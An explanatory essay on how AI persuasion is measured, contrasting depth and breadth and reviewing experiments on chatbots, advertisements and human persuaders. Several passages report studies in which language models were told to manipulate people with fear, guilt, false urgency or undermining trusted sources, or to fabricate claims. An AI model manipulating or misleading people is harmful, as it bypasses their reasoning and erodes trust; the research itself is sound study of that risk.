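# Depth and breadth in measuring AI persuasion

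## What depth and breadth mean

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do. The system may write a post or an advertisement that many people read, or talk with one person and answer their objections. Researchers usually study it by running experiments in which they give people a message or a conversation, measure how much their opinions change, and report the average change per person. That average doesn't include how many people the system would reach outside the experiment.

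Imagine two systems that argue for the same policy, with people rating their agreement from 0 to 100. One system talks to 10,000 people and moves each by 10 points. The other talks to 1,000,000 people and moves each by 0.1 point. The number of people multiplied by the points moved is 100,000 for both. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale, both systems also move the same number of people past the midpoint, since a tenth of 10,000 and a thousandth of 1,000,000 are both 1,000.

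The dangers still differ. If the 10,000 are the voters of one town, or one bank's customers targeted by a fraudster, then one in ten has changed sides and the rest have also moved considerably. Among the million, hardly anyone's views have changed noticeably, but the thousand converts are spread across a large electorate and could decide a close national vote. An experiment with a few thousand participants would easily detect the 10-point effect and almost certainly miss the smaller one.

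Some terms keep these things apart. An *exposure* is one contact between a person and a persuasive message or conversation. *Depth* is how far the belief or behaviour of an exposed person moves because of the exposure. *Breadth* is how many people move at all, whether the system reached them directly or through somebody who passed the argument on. Breadth is narrower than *reach*, the share of a population exposed at least once, because people can see a message and stay exactly where they were. The product in the example is the *total shift*:

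total shift = number of people reached × average shift per person reached

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did this calculation for real content, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes. They tested 130 headlines about COVID-19 vaccines in randomised experiments, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 Facebook links, and combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link. Stories flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation did the most harm per view, but they drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories did less harm per view but were seen far more widely, and in total they lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much. That figure is rough, because most of the links' effects were predicted and the study measured intentions rather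 than vaccinations, but it would have to be more than 46 times too high for the flagged stories to have had the larger total effect.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that this pattern is general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. It is less clear whether chatbots fit the pattern, because people have to choose to start a conversation and keep it going.

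### How an experiment measures depth

Researchers can't observe the same person both having a conversation and not having it, so they randomly assign people to a treated group, which receives the persuasion, and a control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them is due to the persuasion, apart from chance variation. The difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is the *average treatment effect*.

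Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a fairly standard version of this design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals on three 0 to 100 questions, which the researchers averaged. Software then matched each participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that talked about a neutral topic. Participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the second ratings across groups while adjusting for the first. Answering a question twice may shift people's ratings a little, and a friendly chat may leave them more agreeable. The control group also answers twice and has a chat, so subtracting its ratings removes these effects.

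The size of the effect depends on the unit. Suppose the treated group ends with a mean of 58 and the control group with a mean of 50. The effect is 8 *scale points*. If 57% of the treated group and 45% of the control group end up above 50, on the side of support, the effect is 12 *percentage points*. This measures the difference in the share of people on that side, not how far apart the groups' average answers are. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean, is 25 scale points, the 8-point difference is 8/25, or 0.32 *standard deviations*. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it also depends on who took part. In a group with a standard deviation of 20, the same 8 points would be 0.4 standard deviations.

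Published figures often blur these units. Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" for movement along the attitude scale, on which their AI systems beat human persuaders by between 4.1 and 8.2 points, depending on which humans they faced. They also measured how many people switched sides. Among participants who began as opponents, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up in support, 16.5 percentage points more than among those who talked with a human. In their donation experiment, a "percentage point" means one penny of a £1 bonus. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did, while the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher.

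*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), from the year before, gives another example. It tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The chatbot moved people by 0.363 points on an index of three five-point questions, or about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. On the tuition question alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points. A reader who saw these numbers in separate summaries could easily mistake them for three different findings.

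A claim about depth must also state which outcome was measured and when. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded both what people thought of a cause and whether they signed a real petition for it with their name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, so a deep shift in opinion may not come with a deep shift in behaviour. Shifts can also fade, and *persistence* is the fraction of the immediate shift that remains at a later measurement. In the tuition experiment, the shift was 0.363 points at first and 0.206 points five weeks later, a persistence of 57%.

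### Receiving a message and accepting it

An average treatment effect describes people who took in the message, but not how they came to take it in. John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which is influential in political science, divides persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and only then can they accept or reject it. Receiving a message means being exposed to it and understanding it, according to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a one-page summary of the book's axioms. People who are engaged with an issue receive more messages about it. People resist messages that go against their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

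Those two tendencies work against each other because attention and knowledge usually go together. The people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade, and many of those whom a message would persuade aren't paying attention. An experimenter can avoid this problem by paying inattentive people to sit through the message, but a campaign mostly can't. Multiplying the shift measured in a laboratory by the size of a hoped-for audience can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the campaign's effect.

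For a chatbot, the first step is measured by *take-up*, the share of people offered a conversation or message who engage with it. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, a take-up of about 0.9%. If the imaginary system that moved 10,000 people by 10 points had to offer conversations to a million people to reach them, its average effect on everyone who received the offer would be 0.1 point, the same as the other system's. The first system has a deep effect on a few people and the other has a slight effect on everybody, but readers can't distinguish them from an average unless its author states who is in the denominator.

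In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller maintains that the book's core model still works but concedes that it explains the positions people state in surveys, and that party supporters often repeat positions that have little effect on how they vote. The same caution applies to attitude ratings collected a minute after a chat with an AI. A typical AI experiment also exposes participants to only one stream of messages, whereas *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) had already proposed a version of the model in which citizens face two opposing streams.

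Most tests of AI persuasion measure only the second step. They use *forced exposure*, in which researchers assign participants to take in the message and usually pay them to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, did not let them end a conversation before the second turn, and excluded anyone who dropped out before the persuasion began or failed an engagement check. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. These choices make sense for measuring depth, because researchers can't measure the strength of an argument that nobody reads. But they also ensure that participants receive the message, so the study can't measure how many people would otherwise have read it. The researchers write that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that a very persuasive system may still fail to reach its targets.

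Risk assessments have the same gap, and there it matters more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the danger as large-scale shifts in public attitudes, then scores each model on the average opinion shift in a dialogue and the share of dialogues that succeed. Two of the models reached a success rate of 98.8%, but that rate doesn't measure breadth, because it would be the same whether the model went on to talk to fifty people or fifty million. Some tests do not even measure acceptance. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was, and such impressions rarely track how far the message moves people.

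Exceptions include the advertising trial on Meta and *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a field experiment in which chatbots engaged users who had posted toxic comments online.

### Which quantity is the capability?

None of these measures shows whether the influence was fair, because an honest argument and a trick can produce the same shift on a 0 to 100 scale. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. They count it as manipulation when it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that researchers disagree about where manipulation begins.

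There is a good case for treating depth as the capability, because it is the closest of these quantities to a property of the system itself. Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same task and the same kind of participant. Breadth depends on much besides the model, including the budget behind it, the rules of the platform, and whether people want to talk to it. The same model has a different breadth when a lone campaigner uses it than when it is part of a product that people already open every day. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A shift of 0.1 point across 700 million people is as large in total as a 10-point shift in 7 million, but its depth score would be close to zero.

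Which quantity should count as an AI system's persuasive capability depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone choosing between two models before release needs a different number from someone estimating how a model could affect an election. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that durably changing public opinion at scale will stay difficult even with widespread use of AI. Akbulut and colleagues warn that slight harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society. Both could be right about different systems, and a test that measures only how much a paid participant's views change cannot show which is right about a given system.

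## How far one conversation moves a person

Most published figures for the depth of AI persuasion come from one kind of survey experiment. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Its procedure had five steps, and other researchers mostly vary the details.

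1. Participants passed a short writing test, and software gave each of them a political issue at random. They rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words.
2. Software assigned each participant at random to a persuasive conversation, a written persuasive message, or a control group that received no persuasion. For conversations it also drew the model and one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values.
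3. The participant chatted with the model for two to ten turns, a turn being one message and one reply. People could leave after the second turn and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
4. Straight afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again, and the researchers calculated the average treatment effect, adjusted for the first ratings.
5. A month after the first of three experiments, the researchers asked participants for their ratings once more.

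Random assignment makes the comparison fair even without the first rating. But people's final ratings depend heavily on their first ones, so adjusting for the first rating gives a more precise estimate. The first rating also shows who started out opposed.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If a pushy chatbot drives away the people it annoys, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group would have been. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The main results held in a second analysis that assumed none of the dropouts had moved at all.

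The procedure holds many things fixed, including the issue, the side the model takes, the delay before the second rating, and the absence of anyone arguing back. Most importantly, it fixes attention, because exposure is forced and everyone in the conversation group has exchanged at least two messages with the model.

### Policies move more easily than presidential votes

Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, a conversation moved people by an average of 9.4 scale points. The effect was 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The researchers believe the two GPT-4o versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved people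 3.5 points more. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points.

Small models can be strong persuaders. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points, surprisingly little given how much of the worry about AI persuasion is about personal targeting.

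People were harder to persuade about presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments around the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study.

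Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. Those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. Those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one. Each figure combines the effects of both chatbots. The change from before to after a single conversation was smaller, at 2.1 points towards Harris and 1.4 towards Trump, though that comparison has no control group.

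The gaps between opposing chatbots were much wider elsewhere. In Canada they were 8.4 percentage points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift in support reached double digits on the 0 to 100 scale. The most likely explanation is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump, while few Massachusetts voters had a settled view on psychedelics. A single depth score for a model, measured on little-known policies, would badly overstate how far it could move voters in a presidential race.

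Chatbots could also influence elections by changing turnout, but the evidence on this is patchy. In the United States, supporters of each candidate rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher after talking with the chatbot backing their candidate than after talking with the opposing one. The gap was 4 to 5 points among those who hadn't already put their chance of voting at 100%. In Canada, neither chatbot clearly raised turnout intentions among its candidate's supporters overall, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did.

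Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in these election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Their views still shifted, but the result doesn't show what would happen with a chatbot that hid its purpose.

### Against advertisements and expert humans

Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with a realistic estimate for political advertising, which changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The numbers come from different experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to this practice in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and test chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment.

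In an August 2025 experiment, researchers assigned people to watch an unrelated video, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or talk with one of four chatbots. The issue was again in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. In the same team's earlier test, an older model had done no better than human persuasion, so the newer models seem to have improved.

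The experiment also covered the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the campaign video for that issue blank. The researchers instead took an estimate from their earlier study and reweighted it to match the new participants, which put the video's effect at 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In November 2025 they tested newer models on another 6,157 people, and this time the models always argued against the participant's existing view. Effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. That experiment included no advertisement, so the direct evidence that chatbots persuade people more than campaign videos do comes from a single issue, where the gap is large and unlikely to be chance.

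A video is a fairly weak comparison because it can't answer objections. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues instead used people, who could answer them. The tournament winners in the table below were the best 87 of 1,154 ordinary participants, and the 56 debaters included four world champions. Prizes went up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in scale points |
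|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

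The debaters received unusually extensive coaching. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations to see how far each had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated the effects of individual laypeople and debaters, and none of these 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

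However, these people were typing to strangers. A canvasser who relies on voice and presence can't use them in a text box, and the software blocked everyone from pasting in prepared answers. The results are weak evidence about persuasion in person, or by someone the listener already trusts.

### What happens at human speed

In the ordinary condition, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the AI was made to wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The slowed AI's conversations had about as many turns as the fast one's, so extra turns do not explain the fast AI's lead.

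It is less certain what the extra words contribute. Hackenburg and colleagues think they contribute factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when the researchers slowed the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

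False claims don't seem to make the AI more persuasive, though. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The more persuasive models were often less accurate, perhaps because a model that makes more claims starts to run out of good ones. David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 policy study and the election study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

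Chen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that claims explain the persuasion. They used the same fact-heavy instruction as the 2025 policy study, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not clearly associated with attitude change. Speed and length together do matter, because the researchers deliberately changed both and the effect fell. It is reasonable to guess that claims cause the persuasion, but a correlation across 13 group averages can't settle it, since the groups differed in many other ways.

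### How much of the shift lasts

After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 policy study, and roughly a third remained in the American election experiment. The tuition chatbot from the same year is at the high end, with 57% of its effect remaining after five weeks.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 experiments again in September 2026. Of roughly 4,000 people from the policy conversations, 2,782 gave new ratings, 5 to 10 months after the original chat. The AI's effect in those conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, a persistence of about 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is quite uncertain, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points.

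These numbers don't fit a steady rate of fading. A shift that lost 60% of its remaining size every month would be at about 0.01% of its original size after ten months. Most of the loss seems to come early, and a small remainder lasts much longer. The studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough picture.

An old objection to survey experiments is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. A control group doesn't fully remove this problem, because only the people in the persuasive conversation know which way the chatbot was pushing. But someone who was only being polite has little reason to give the same answer ten months later, so the 1.9 points that remained are probably a real change of opinion. Some of the original 12.9 points may still have been politeness.

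### From opinions to actions

Another way to answer the politeness objection is to ask people to give something up. In the donation experiment from 2026, participants could give any part of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

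This shows that AI conversations can change behaviour as well as survey answers, at least when the behaviour costs pennies and comes right after the chat. But the AI had different instructions here. It was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, which shift attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

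Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both beliefs and actions. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and tested Gemini 3 Pro in three domains. On public policy, the model argued for or against a proposal. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements.

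The comparison group read a set of one-sided information cards. Everyone else talked with one of two versions of the model for at least five turns. Both versions had a hidden goal, but one was told not to deceive or invent information, while the other was told to use manipulative tactics.

Afterwards the researchers offered participants two kinds of action. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak with a financial or health adviser. The second was to donate part of their bonus, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The table gives the percentage of people who took each action, calculated from the study's counts. The three numbers in each cell are for the cards, the model with only a goal, and the model with instructions to manipulate.

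| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted side | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Strengthened an existing leaning | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Made a commitment in principle | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Committed money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

The first row covers people who began opposed to the position being argued. The second covers people who began neutral or already leaning toward it, and a person counts as strengthened only if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

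A larger change in belief doesn't always come with a larger change in action. On public policy, the conversations led many more people to switch views than the cards did, and somewhat more to sign a petition, but donations were higher by an amount small enough to be chance. Part of the rise in signatures may follow from the switches, because the researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final view. In finance, by contrast, people were more willing to stake their bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, but hardly more willing to ask for an adviser. Participants in India made more commitments on policy and health than those in the other two countries, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

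The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, among people who began on the other side, 327 of those who talked with the manipulative version switched and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. Among the card readers, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. But the share who switched was 65% in the first group and 35% in the second, so switching was about 1.9 times as common, not 3.4 times.

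The comparison matters just as much. The cards were one-sided, so the study measures what a conversation adds to a slanted text, while the other experiments compare a conversation with no persuasion at all. The health cards strengthened the leanings of 58% of readers and the finance cards only 17%, so the finance chatbot had far more room to add to the effect of its cards.

### Manipulative tactics and success

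In Akbulut and colleagues' study of public policy, counting Gemini's manipulative replies would not have helped developers predict how many people it would sway. Another language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet the two versions were nearly equally successful, and chance could explain all the differences between them on policy.

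One possible reason is that the tactics have opposite effects. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt had fewer belief changes, while those in which the model maligned a group of people or cast doubt on the participant's usual sources of information had more. These are only correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since a model may appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting. The count of tactics is also noisy, which would make any real relationship look weaker. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

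The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in the other domains. In health, 55% of opponents switched after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the version given only a goal. The manipulative version also strengthened leanings more often in both health and finance. The researchers counted tactics only on policy, so it's unclear whether the tactics caused these differences. Participants found the health chatbots repetitive and unhelpful, especially the version with only a goal, and the researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to its script. If so, the instruction to manipulate may have helped mainly by making the model follow that script less rigidly.

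Counting manipulative tactics can't replace measuring belief change. The count is still useful, because a developer may object to a model frightening people whether or not the fear changes their beliefs.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Some developers have asked readers how persuasive a text seems, which is much cheaper than running a controlled experiment. But these ratings have no control group. A reader who already agrees with an argument may call it compelling without changing their view. A reader who dislikes it may give it a low mark and still remember its main fact a week later. When people judge how well a text would persuade others, they are guessing. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* summarises earlier research as showing that people's liking for a message and its power to persuade often go together, but that making people like a message more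 doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

In the conversation studies, higher ratings for a chatbot did not always go with larger effects. Participants in the DeepMind experiments rated the policy chatbot as more knowledgeable and helpful, on average, than the finance one, but the finance chatbot produced much larger gains over its cards. The difference in cards explains some of that. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to human speed, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like but were less persuaded by it.

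Some ratings did match the persuasive effect. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments nearly 12 points weaker, and those arguments did persuade them less. But an evaluator with only the ratings could not have known to trust those for argument strength and ignore those for human-likeness. Ratings can also be a result of persuasion. After the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about its methods, and the researchers suspect that this partly reflects a general feeling of having been convinced.

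### What a conversation adds to a minute of reading

In the 2025 policy study, some people read a single 200-word message by an AI instead of chatting with one. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The message takes about a minute to read and had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The ratio was similar in the tuition experiment, where the effect was 13.5 percentage points for a video of a minute or less and 20.3 for a chatbot.

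Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, report that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their experiments were smaller than the study that found an advantage for conversation, and a gap of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample. The two results are therefore compatible, and the larger study is the better guide to whether the advantage exists.

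Together, these experiments strongly suggest that AI systems can substantially change attentive people's views on policy questions. On the 2025 figures, however, a written message would produce a larger total shift if it had more than about one and a half times as many attentive readers as the chatbot had conversations, assuming both shifts lasted equally well.

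## What an average shift hides

An average treatment effect mixes depth and breadth. If a chatbot moves people by an average of 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, it may have moved everyone by 2 points, or moved one person in fifty from 0 to 100 and left the other 49 unchanged. It may also have moved 60% of people 10 points towards its position and the other 40% 10 points away. The average of 9.4 points in the 2025 British policy experiments is just as ambiguous. This ambiguity matters most for harms that depend on a few extreme cases.

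### Converts and people driven away

Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, 50% of the control group supports a policy and 52% of the treated group does. The message may have converted more than 2% of people, because it may also have driven others away. Some people would support the policy with or without the message, and some would oppose it either way. Converts support it only if they receive the message, and people driven away support it only if they don't. The difference between the groups equals the share of converts minus the share of people driven away, so it could come from a few converts and nobody driven away, or from many of both.

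| Assumption | Converts | Driven away | Support either way | Oppose either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message drives nobody away | 2% | 0% | 50% | 48% |
| A person's answers with and without the message are unrelated | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| The message changes as many answers as possible | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0% |

In every row, support is 50% without the message and 52% with it. The share of converts can't go above 50%, because only half the group would oppose the policy without the message. The share of converts is 2% only if the message turns no supporters against the policy.

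Random assignment can't settle which row is right, because researchers still see only one of each participant's two possible answers. A larger sample would measure the 50% and the 52% more precisely and leave the range of possible converts as wide as before. If p₀ is the share of support in the control group and p₁ the share in the treated group, the limits are:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share converted ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

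They follow from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how often two things can happen together when we know only how often each happens separately. Jun and Lee (2025) apply these bounds to persuasion in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Medical researchers face the same problem, since a drug with no average effect may still help many patients and harm just as many. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025) write in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* that the assumption in the middle row of the table would almost always be unrealistic. People who would support a policy without a message usually support it with one too, so the truth probably lies between the first two rows, though we can't prove this from the two percentages alone.

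Information from before the experiment can narrow the range. Suppose half the participants already leaned towards the policy, and their support is 90% in the control group and 92% in the treated group, while support in the other half is 10% and 12%. The overall figures are still 50% and 52%. But at most 10% of the first half can be converts, because only 10% would oppose the policy without the message. At most 12% of the second half can be converts, because only 12% support it after the message. The upper limit for the whole group drops from 50% to 11%.

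### The persuasion rate

A rise in support from 98% to 100% converts everybody who was left to convert, while a rise from 0% to 2% converts hardly anyone. The *persuasion rate*, which DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) introduced in *The Fox News Effect*, takes account of this difference. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not have acted that way anyway:

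persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups who take the action, and e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message. The last term, y₀, is the share who would act without any message. Researchers often can't observe y₀, so they use y_C instead. In the example, everyone in the treated group and nobody in the control group receives the message, so the rate is (0.02 / 1) × (1 / 0.5), or 4%.

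The corrections can be much larger. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point in a population where 80% already vote. If only 10% of the treated group received the mailing, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

The result also depends heavily on who counts as having received the message. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where Fox News had arrived on cable. If the audience is everyone who recalled watching in the past week, Fox News convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If the audience is only people whose diaries recorded at least one full half-hour of viewing, the figure is 11% to 28%. A chatbot's persuasion rate would likewise depend on whether the audience included people who sent one message and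 left.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, explain when the persuasion rate can be read as the share of people who would otherwise refuse that the message converts. The message must not put off anyone who would otherwise agree, and researchers must assign it at random. Everyone in the treated group and no one in the control group must receive it.

Without full compliance, the formula can give an impossible answer. Jun and Lee reanalysed 701 people from a field experiment that gave some of them free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*. About 35% of those with a subscription reported voting for the Democratic candidate for governor, compared with 30% of the rest. But the subscriptions raised the share who regularly read a newspaper only from 50% to 56%, so the formula gives a persuasion rate of 110%. It goes wrong because it uses the voting habits of the whole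 control group, and the few people who started reading because of the offer may have had quite different habits. Jun and Lee's own method puts the rate for the whole sample between 7% and 63%.

AI experiments usually assign conversations at random, and forced exposure brings them close to full compliance. The assumption that a chatbot drives nobody away from the position it argues for is much harder to believe. If it does drive some people away, the share of would-be opponents it converts could be anywhere from the 4% in the example to 100%.

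### What a first rating adds

Ratings taken before a conversation can greatly narrow the possible range for the share of people it converted. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the model. Everyone started above the midpoint of a 0 to 100 belief scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. By the formula above, the conversation brought between 25.0% and 27.4% of people below the midpoint who would otherwise have stayed above it. Apart from sampling error, the range is this narrow because so few people in the control group crossed the midpoint.

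It is harder to tell how far the conversation moved any one person, because ratings can change even when opinions don't. Someone who answers 60 today might answer 70 tomorrow after reading the question slightly differently. Suppose these random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points in each rating. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 8% of people will seem to move at least 20 points towards the chatbot's position, and another 8% at least 20 points away from it, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

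Selecting people with extreme views adds a second distortion. Some people who rate a belief at 90 hold it less strongly and happened to answer high, so when the group answers again, its ratings will on average be closer to the middle. This is called *regression to the mean*. If true opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and the errors are as before, people who first answer 90 will average 82 the second time. A chatbot that argued against their view would seem to have moved them 8 points even if it had no effect.

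The 2024 conspiracy experiments selected believers, so some decline was likely even without persuasion. Average belief fell by 1.0% in the control group of the first experiment and 2.9% in the second, compared with 21.4% and 19.4% in the treated groups. Regression to the mean could explain the control groups' declines, although the neutral chat or the repeated question might have contributed. The treated groups' declines are far too large to be an artefact of selection. The average effect had not clearly faded two months later.

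Researchers can account for false movers by comparing the whole distribution of changes with the control group's. For every distance, they can plot the share of each group that moved at least that far towards the chatbot's position, and do the same for movement away from it. If 14% of the treated group and 8% of the control group moved at least 20 points towards the chatbot's position, the extra 6 percentage points can't be ordinary noise if the samples are large enough. If a larger share of the treated group than of the control group also moved a long way in the opposite direction, the conversation probably pushed some people away from the chatbot's position.

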